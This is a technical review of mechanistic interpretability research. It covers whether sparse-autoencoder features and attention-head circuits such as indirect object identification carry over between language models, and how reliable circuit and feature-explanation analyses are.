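This correlation is partly a product of the training. The objective rewards latents for reconstructing other models' activations as well as their own model's, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may reflect that pressure. An earlier method, SPARC, shows that such correlations can be misleading. Its latents correlated across models even better than SharedSAE's when it selected the active latents using all four models together. When it selected them using each model alone, SPARC fell behind SharedSAE, and the variation it explained in Gemma 3 dropped from 63%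 to 25%. SharedSAE avoids this problem by using one randomly selected model to choose the latents for all of them in half of its training steps.

Ognev and colleagues also attached new models to the finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder for each, and reached nearly the accuracy of dedicated SAEs. This is closer to a held-out test because the new models had no influence on the dictionary. But the training pushes each new encoder to select the same latents as the original models. The result therefore shows that the new models contain the information behind those latents, though an SAE trained on one of those models alone might have divided that information differently.

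Researchers can also use joint dictionaries to look for differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and another on GPT-OSS-20B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The study used steering to check features that seemed to explain differences in behaviour. Most other comparisons between models lack this kind of causal test.

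### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Some researchers expect this kind of agreement to grow. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. According to Lan and colleagues' summary of its evidence, vision and language models represent things more similarly as they gain parameters and better training methods. If the trend continues, findings about one large model might increasingly apply to others.

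Critics dispute how far the convergence goes, partly because the similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues examined tend to rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Their proposed correction is also disputed, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Ognev and colleagues treat the convergence hypothesis only as a possible explanation for their results, and claim only that a shared dictionary exists for the models they tested.

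The hypothesis has less bearing on whether individual features recur than its name suggests, because it concerns how a model arranges things relative to one another. The two SAEs that divided up a plane differently would satisfy it perfectly while sharing no features. So even if the hypothesis is true, a researcher who finds a particular latent in one model can't assume that an SAE on another model will contain it. For the same reason, the tiny share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium isn't evidence against the hypothesis.

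The similarities found so far may also come from similar training data. Pythia-160M and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, and the two Gemma 2 models come from one developer. If similar training data explains the similar features, models trained on different data would have less similar features.

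## Do circuits carry over to larger models and other model families?

Researchers have looked for GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in other models more often than any other circuit. It has several parts, so another model can have only some of them.

### The original IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues began with a simple procedure that solves the task: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", this leaves "Mary". They concluded that attention heads in GPT-2 small do much the same thing:

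1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. Induction heads arrive at the same information by a longer route. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", which also marks the name as a repeat.
3. At the last word, "to", four S-Inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". Their output makes later heads attend less to "John".
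4. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two more classes are negative name-mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup name-mover heads, which take over if the regular ones fail.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run along a single route. If the correct name's raw score then fell sharply relative to the wrong name's, that route mattered. They first identified the name-mover heads, then the heads that determine where the name-movers attend, and so on.

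The 26 heads in the circuit keep 87% of the full model's lead when everything else is replaced by average activity. But the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest gap they found was also 87% of the original lead. The account also leaves out the MLPs, although GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

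The circuit did help predict a mistake. It detects repeated names, so repeating both names in a sentence should cause errors. Adding a second "Mary" made the model assign the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while adding a third "John" had no such effect.

The backup heads make it harder to compare models by ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers from GPT-2 small, the backup heads compensated, and the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. Ablation alone would suggest that the heads that normally produce the answer contribute little.

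### The same steps in larger Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They used four tasks: IOI, greater-than, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each model and checkpoint, they used an automated method to score the connections between components, then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of performance.

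The relevant types of attention head appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion.

Individual heads sometimes changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which helps it continue sequences such as the days of the week, faded near the end of training as a head in another layer took over. A list of heads can therefore go out of date during a single training run, even though performance stayed roughly level through these changes.

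To find out whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured three things in the IOI circuit of each model from 160 million parameters up:

- how much of the attention heads' direct effect on the answer came from name-mover and copy-suppression heads (copy-suppression heads lower the score of words that have already appeared);
- how much of the influence on the name-movers came from S-Inhibition heads;
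- how much of the influence on the S-Inhibition heads came from induction and duplicate-token heads.

The first share stayed above 70% and the others were generally above 50%. None of them shifted suddenly when individual heads changed function. This is good evidence that the Pythia models solve IOI in broadly the same way as each other and as GPT-2 small.

The circuits differed in some ways between models. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mainly lower the score of the wrong name. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Pythia has only six model sizes in the range studied, so the lower correlations could be due to chance.

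The conclusion about algorithms is based only on IOI, because Tigges and colleagues didn't run the three measurements on the other tasks. It is also based on only one model family, trained on one dataset. The third measurement is lenient because it counts any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, and they don't report what share a random set of heads would reach. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

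The study didn't trace circuits in the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because doing so would have taken too much compute. These two models learned IOI more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the pace of Pythia-160M. The study doesn't explain why, so it would be risky to assume that their circuits are the same as those in the smaller models.

### Induction heads and successor heads

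Some types of attention head recur in every model family where researchers have looked for them. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports that removing three to six induction heads makes every model tested worse at completing repeated text. The models range from 51 million to about 1 billion active parameters and include Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

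The evidence is stronger for some of these models than for others. In a 124-million-parameter model built like GPT-2, removing six heads cut accuracy on repeated random tokens from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it only to 10.6%. But OLMo 1B started at 1% on this test, about 20 correct answers out of 2,000, so even losing the ability completely would have changed very few answers.

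Changing the training text doesn't necessarily change which heads are induction heads. Partway through training, the 124-million-parameter model's text changed from one collection of English web pages to another. About half a billion tokens later, the model still had the same five induction heads. This is a mild test, because the two collections are similar and the heads had already formed.

The position of a head type varies more between models. In each of three models, Xu found one head that attended exceptionally strongly to the previous token. This head was about halfway through the GPT-2-style model, a third of the way through Pythia-160M and a quarter of the way through Pythia-410M.

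The case for successor heads is stronger, because their definition is precise and applies unchanged to any transformer. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, asked what a head would contribute if it attended only to a token such as "Monday". They calculated this from the model's weights:

*W*ᵤ *W*ₒᵥ MLP₀(*W*ₑ)

From right to left, *W*ₑ turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP, *W*ₒᵥ is the matrix the head applies to the vector it attends to, and *W*ᵤ converts the result into a score for every possible next token. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, months and letters.

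Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They reported the best head in each model, which usually makes a chance match more likely. But luck is an implausible explanation here, because to pass for "57", a head must rank "58" above all the other numbers in the list.

Gould and colleagues also studied how one of these heads works in Pythia-1.4B. The vectors it receives contain a feature for the last digit of a token's place in its sequence, so "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. A simple classifier trained only on numbers identified this digit correctly for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as days and letters. They report similar representations in other models, but analyzed only Pythia-1.4B in detail.

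The same type of head can serve different purposes in different models. Induction heads were first known for predicting the next token in repeated text. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, they mainly indicate where the repeated name first appeared.

### An early test at 70 billion parameters

All of these models are small compared with Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the text of the right answer to the letter that labels it.

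Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output, much as name-mover heads copy names.

Lieberum and colleagues only partly explained how these heads find the right letter. The heads seemed to use a feature that represents an item's place in a list, such as "third option". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this feature no longer fully accounted for where the heads attended.

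The study shows that methods developed on small models can work on a much larger one, but it doesn't test whether a circuit carries over. When Chinchilla models had to answer with a letter, those with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 68%. The smaller models therefore had no working circuit to compare with the largest model's. Xu cites the study as showing that different models use different heads for the same task, but it could not have shown this.

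### Different heads matter most in three model families

The strongest evidence against a universal IOI circuit comes from Xu's comparison of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All three prefer the correct name to the wrong one in nearly every sentence. When Xu removed each type of head, the share of sentences in which the correct name was the model's top prediction changed as follows:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
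|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

*Change in IOI accuracy, in percentage points.*

The largest drop comes from a different type of head in each model: previous-token heads in Pythia (82 points), S-Inhibition heads in OLMo (32) and name-movers in OLMoE (18). Xu concludes that researchers should work out the circuit again for each model.

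S-Inhibition heads contribute to the task in all three models, but comparing only the largest drops hides this. They matter almost equally in Pythia and OLMo, though they come second in Pythia because the previous-token effect is so large. In OLMoE, removing them greatly reduced the correct name's lead but left accuracy unchanged.

The size of some effects is also uncertain. Xu first compared removing OLMo's S-Inhibition heads with removing a single random set of heads, which happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, and so described the ratio between the two effects as infinite. With ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points and the ratio dropped to 4.8. The S-Inhibition result is still about 2.7 standard deviations from the random average, so it is probably real, but the name-mover result in OLMo is less than one standard deviation away.

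Xu doesn't report the ten-set control for the 82-point drop in Pythia, the largest effect. Removing the same heads left Pythia's accuracy on greater-than unchanged, which is some indirect evidence that the removal doesn't simply break the model. It's less clear what the heads contribute. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads provide input to the induction heads, but removing Pythia's induction heads caused a drop of only 1 point.

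Name-movers in Pythia may also matter more than they appear to in the table. Removing them alone raised accuracy, but removing them together with the S-Inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points and left the model slightly biased toward the wrong name. Removing the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points. Xu gives no random control for the combined removal, but the result would make sense if other heads normally compensate for the name-movers.

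This would help explain the apparent conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found that name-movers and copy-suppression heads provide most of the direct effect on the answer in Pythia models of various sizes. A head can have a large direct effect and still be easy to replace, as the name-movers in GPT-2 small are. The two studies also chose heads differently. Tigges and colleagues required name-movers to copy the names they attend to, while Xu selected them only by where they attend.

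Xu repeated the comparison on three more tasks, including remembering which of two people lives in which city. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model matched in both the most important type of head and the size of its effect. This standard is very strict, because two effects will almost never be exactly equal. On the city task, previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points), which most readers would count as agreement.

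The other tasks do support Xu's broader point. Removing five heads that attend to the starting year cut greater-than accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, but by only 1 point in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE. In the test of sequences such as days and months, removing previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's score by 58 points, while removing five candidate successor heads lowered it by 2. This doesn't contradict Gould and colleagues, who defined successor heads by what they write. Xu chose the candidates by where they attend, and so may have removed different heads.

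Previous-token heads were the most important type in OLMoE on three of the four tasks, and Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally depend on them. This is a guess based on one such model, and on the greater-than task these heads led the next type by only about 1 point. There was also only one training run per family. Retrained copies of the same model can differ, so some of the differences between families may come from the random seed.

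Xu also states that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters can't do IOI, reporting that it prefers the correct name in only 57% of sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% for GPT-2 small. These are probably different models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the model that Xu calls GPT-2 124M is a reproduction trained on other text, and the comparison paper probably used it too. If so, the 57% figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's model, but it shows that two networks with the same architecture can differ in whether they perform the task. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-160M learns IOI about as well as much larger models, so the task doesn't require about a billion parameters.

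### Components that every task uses

Two models' circuits could also look alike because both contain parts that the models need for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested how specific circuits are to their tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks included IOI, addition and school science questions.

For each prompt, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. These circuits were consistent across prompts, typically containing 89% of the components selected for any one prompt, and removing them usually did more damage than removing random components.

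But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuit of a different task. The difference was 5.4 points with a second way of scoring importance.

When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, the pattern reversed. The difference rose to 29.4 points, so the circuits were much more specific, but they typically covered only 4% of the neurons selected for any one prompt. IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy on the task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo 2 1B through training and found that circuits became less consistent from prompt to prompt after the first 32 billion tokens.

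MLP blocks make up much of the overlap between circuits for different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the start of the text.

In the Gemma models, overlap was almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23, and 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks.

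This could easily mislead a comparison between models. Suppose a researcher finds that the IOI circuits of two models both consist mainly of MLP blocks at similar depths. The same might be true of their addition circuits, so the similarity alone wouldn't show that the IOI circuit is universal. A useful control would be to compare one model's IOI circuit with the other's addition circuit. If they match as well as the two IOI circuits do, the resemblance isn't specific to IOI. Li and Subramani compared tasks only within each model, so they didn't run this control.

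Attention heads can also serve several tasks. Li and Subramani report that Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also belonged to its circuit for naming the colours of objects. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and reports that most tasks use the same attention heads in early layers, while later layers contain parts specific to groups of related tasks. Finding the same late-layer mechanism in two models is therefore better evidence of a shared circuit than finding the same early-layer mechanism.

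Some circuits rely on components specific to their task. Li and Subramani removed the components of the addition circuit that weren't also in the circuit of the task being compared. This eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Addition would therefore be a better test of whether circuits carry over than a task whose circuit consists mostly of shared components.

### What carries over, and up to what size

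How well a circuit carries over depends on the level at which it is described. The exact heads don't carry over, and in Pythia-160M they changed even during training. The roles of individual heads carry over best, since induction and successor heads appear in several model families and over a wide range of sizes.

Algorithms carry over to an intermediate degree. The main steps of the IOI algorithm recur in Pythia models of different sizes, but Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE depend on different types of head to different degrees. Xu removed groups of heads without tracing how one group influences the next, so the three models could still use the same steps with different backup heads. Applying the three measurements from Tigges and colleagues to OLMo and OLMoE would test this directly.

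The range of sizes also depends on the claim:

| Claim | Model families | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Successor heads exist | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 | 31 million to 12 billion |
| The IOI steps recur | Pythia | 160 million to 2.8 billion |
| Removing induction heads harms the completion of repeated text | GPT-2-style, Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | 51 million to about 1 billion active |
| The most important IOI heads differ | Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | About 1 billion active |
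| "Correct letter" heads choose the answer | Chinchilla | 70 billion only |

None of these studies follows a circuit from a small model to one with more than 12 billion parameters, and patterns in small models can break down after a modest increase in size. Xu found that the share of heads whose attention to induction targets was clearly above chance was nearly the same in Pythia-160M (18.1%) and Pythia-410M (18.5%), but it was 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 27.3% in OLMoE and 4.7% in OLMo 1B. Applying the IOI result to a model the size of Chinchilla would be an extrapolation, since Chinchilla is 25 times the size of the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit.

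## When two analyses disagree, is the cause the model or the method?

The disagreement between Tigges and colleagues and Xu over Pythia's name-mover heads may come from their methods more than from Pythia itself. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is a cleaner example because it reanalysed the same model that Hanna and colleagues had studied. Both examined how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the MLPs' output with sparse features. Goodfire also found features that favour later years, but the most influential one favoured much the same years whatever the starting year was.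 Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many prompts, whereas Goodfire chose its features using the 1711 prompt alone. If Goodfire had used a different model, readers could easily have mistaken this discrepancy for a difference between models.

Researchers can learn little from comparing two models until they know how well repeated analyses of one model agree. Suppose the IOI circuits of models A and B overlap by 10%, meaning that 10% of the connections found in either circuit are in both. If repeated analyses of A overlap by only 14%, and the same is true of B, then 10% is close to the most overlap this method can be expected to find, and the models may well share a circuit. If repeated analyses of each model overlap by 90%, nearly all of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

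### 15,840 analyses of one task in one model

The 14% isn't far-fetched. It is about the average overlap that Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found between IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

Mahale varied seven analysis choices, such as how to score connections, what to replace removed ones with, which metric to use and how to set the circuit's size. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. The plan allowed 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed on the task, which left 15,840. Of those, 7,561 produced a result, and the other 8,279 did not because no circuit met the rule for choosing a size.

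Most pairs overlapped less than the average. The median pair shared 4% of its connections, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 80%. The median is still far above chance, since two random sets of 200 connections would overlap by about 0.3%.

Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The statement gives the part of the model where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. Nine different statements came up. If *nᵢ* of the *N* analyses produce statement *i*, the chance that two analyses produce different statements is

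*F* = 1 − Σ*ᵢ* *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Mahale calls this the flip rate, and it was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is in the early layers and involves many components. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers and involves few.

Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file such a statement only if enough defensible analyses support it. With π* as the share of analyses behind the most common statement, and α as the tolerated share of dissent, the filability criterion is

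π* ≥ 1 − α

Even at a tolerance of 20%, the statement would need 80% support, about twice what it had. The criterion is less strict than it looks, because a statement would pass if 80% of analyses gave it and the other 20% all gave another, even though two analyses picked at random would disagree 32% of the time. The criterion also measures only agreement, so a statement could pass because every method shares the same flaw.

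Circuit size explains much of the flip rate. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the most common statement, and they account for most of its support. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, so more than a quarter of pairs still placed the behaviour in different parts of the model. Random circuits had a flip rate of 38.2% on the same test, which shows that the discovered circuits carry information.

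Of the seven choices, the metric had the most influence, but the flip rate would still be 59.4% if every analyst used the same metric.

The study covers one task on one model, GPT-2 small, without retraining it. The "seeds" among the seven choices only determined which prompts the analysis sampled, and fixing them barely changed the flip rate. The results therefore measure agreement between analyses of the same model and can't show whether circuits differ between models. Mahale had registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

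### Different circuits that work alike

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits that overlapped only partly, but concluded that the circuits worked in the same way. The paper studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads a random series of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the series again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time.

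They sorted the words into four bands by how often each appears in Pythia's training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For every model and condition they drew three sets of prompts and searched for a circuit in each, for 75 circuits in total. This gives two kinds of overlap, one for circuits from the same band and one for circuits from different bands:

| Model | Same band | Different bands |
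|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 80% | 76% |
| Pythia-160M | 59% | 56% |
| Pythia-410M | 45% | 43% |
| Pythia-1B | 48% | 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 39% | 37% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found twice for the same frequency band differ almost as much as circuits found for rare and common words, as the last figure and the column beside it show. Copying rare and common words with largely different circuits therefore can't be the main reason for the difference in the last figure.

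To test whether the remaining difference matters, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the extra connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. The connections that seemed specialised therefore help with copying in general. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance.

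They attribute this to redundancy. If a model has several routes that do the same job, a search that removes connections one at a time has to keep some routes and drop others, and a small difference in the prompts can change which ones it keeps.

A method that never detected a difference would have given the same result, so they also tested it where they knew a difference existed. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, compared with 14% expected from their size alone. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

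### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits can't be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because they don't succeed on the same prompts. The evidence is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. Their kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

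This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names. Low agreement between circuits that can't do the task doesn't show that GPT-2 small has several ways of doing it. In the best-performing size group, the circuits reached 95% accuracy and agreed on about 92% of prompts. Kappa was still low, but because these circuits made few mistakes, that mainly means they made them on different prompts.

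The equivalent figure from Bayat Makou and colleagues is also inconclusive. In their four larger models, two circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, which they count as support for a shared mechanism. But the circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The experiments with added connections are much better evidence.

The larger difference between the studies is what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method with fixed settings for each model and changed only the words in the prompts. They chose settings that gave working circuits, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the settings and kept whatever circuits resulted.

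The search methods differed too. Mahale's methods estimate the importance of each connection separately and keep those with the highest scores. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a method of this type at the circuit sizes used in their main analysis, it recovered only 2% to 15% of accuracy in the larger models, while their own method recovered 79% to 99%. They suggest that connections chosen separately may not join up into a working circuit.

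The two results are therefore compatible. Analysts who share a good recipe will probably find circuits that work alike, even if the lists of connections differ. Those who choose their own may describe the same model in contradictory ways. Even among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs led to different statements, so tiny, broken circuits don't fully explain Mahale's result. Repeating Mahale's comparison with only the circuits that perform the task well would show how much disagreement remains.

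### Circuits as estimates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace the instability to the first step of the analysis. A circuit search scores how much each connection matters on each prompt, averages the scores and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Like an opinion poll, this produces an estimate from a sample, but papers usually report it without a margin of error.

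Researchers calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on every prompt in the IOI task. A connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. When they estimated the effects with a commonly used fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average.

They then repeated the whole search on altered sets of prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from new datasets overlapped by 79%, and circuits from paraphrased prompts by 80%. The overlap fell to 56% when they drew prompts at random from one dataset with replacement, so that some prompts were repeated and others left out. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, which may partly explain why its circuits were the least stable.

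Changing the settings sometimes produced circuits with almost nothing in common. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant's IOI circuit overlapped by 7% with the most typical circuit. But these circuits had only nine and six connections, and they shared one. Every IOI circuit in that comparison also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the method may have failed to find a circuit, as with Mahale's smallest circuits.

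Circuits found in GPT-2 small were more consistent than those found in either Llama model. A researcher who assumes that a larger model has the same within-model agreement as GPT-2 small could therefore mistake a difference in stability for a difference in mechanism.

More data would reduce sampling error, but it can't help if several circuits explain a model equally well. In that case, asking whether two models have "the same circuit" wrongly assumes that each has just one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits strongly non-unique if two of them preserve performance equally well, within a set tolerance, and barely overlap. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and others had earlier listed every explanation of small networks trained on logic problems. They found that many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, that a single circuit could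 fit several interpretations, and that the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

The usual scores also don't reliably identify the better of two circuits. These scores replace everything outside the circuit and measure how close the output stays to the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared circuits of equal size from four search methods and found that, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well in 13% to 24% of pairs. The type of replacement can greatly affect this error rate. In a separate test on the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored better in 4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and in 53% when they were zeros.

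### Scores for explanations of features

The same problem arises at the next step, when researchers interpret the features. An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, so language models usually write the explanations and score each one by how well it predicts when its latent is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these scores depend on the procedure, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus.

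They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC near 1 means that latents keep their scores when the procedure changes, and an ICC near 0 means that their scores are mostly noise. In one scoring method, simulation, a language model predicts a latent's activity token by token. In another, detection, it predicts only which passages activate the latent. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample of example texts, the ICC for Pythia was −0.02 with simulation and 0.18 with detection. Rewording the explanations changed the scores little, with ICCs of 0.86 and 0.82.

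Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text, but the ten features with the highest scores on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another only about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who compares the most interpretable features of two models may therefore find no matches even if the models are identical.

The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores, less than the choices of text, sample, explaining model and wording accounted for together. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the proportions could differ with other scoring models or layers.

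### Networks that have learned nothing

High agreement can also be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia networks with random weights. In many settings, the latents' explanation scores and the SAEs' reconstruction of the activations were similar to those for trained models.

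An untrained transformer can't have learned any concepts from text, but its activations still depend on which token it received. An SAE can therefore find latents that respond to a single word, and a language model can easily explain them. The features that match best across trained models also tend to be this simple, so some of that agreement might appear without any training. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

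A related control uses artificial data with known features. According to van der Ben and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs can score well on the standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity while detecting only a small share of the true features.

Claims that a model implements a particular algorithm need the same caution. Sutter and colleagues found that untrained language models matched an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) perfectly when the map between model and algorithm was flexible enough. Méloux and colleagues call such false positives "dead salmon" artefacts, after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.

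Each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size, which shows that the search works better than random selection in that trained model. Testing whether the result depends on training requires a different control, an untrained network.

### Circuits with a guarantee

One response to instability is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes in the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with any existing search method:

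1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*, and search for a circuit in what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, and reject it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, leave it undecided and out of the final circuit.

They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that each decision to keep or reject a component would stay the same after up to *r* additions, removals or substitutions in the original dataset, where

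*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With their usual settings for image models, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Covering 59 changes with the same τ would mean deleting 99% of the examples in every run, which requires a large dataset.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they kept 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections than ordinary circuits at their best size. On the greater-than task, they did so with 75% fewer. This suggests that many of the connections an ordinary search includes are unnecessary.

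The guarantee from Anani and colleagues covers only the choice of examples. They fix the search method, the metric and the model, so another metric could produce a different circuit with an equally valid certificate. The guarantee also doesn't cover a retrained copy of the model. Certification could still help in comparing models, because it would reduce the noise that the choice of examples adds to each model's results.

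### A fair comparison between two models

A researcher who wants to know whether two models share a mechanism can separate the model from the method as follows:

1. Fix the prompts, search method, metric, circuit size and matching rule before looking at the second model, and check that the settings produce circuits that perform the task in both.
2. Repeat the analysis within each model on fresh samples of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five repeats for models with a billion or more parameters.
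3. Run the same analysis on untrained networks with the same architectures.

Researchers can match attention heads by number in two analyses of one model, but they have to match heads across separately trained models by behaviour, which introduces errors. They should therefore match heads by behaviour in both comparisons. Otherwise the matching errors will make the models look more different than they are.

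Suppose that repeated analyses overlap by 60% in model A and by 40% in model B. These invented results would then support different conclusions:

| A compared with B | Untrained A compared with untrained B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3% | The models may share the mechanism, and the method accounts for the disagreement |
| 12% | 3% | The models differ, at least under these settings |
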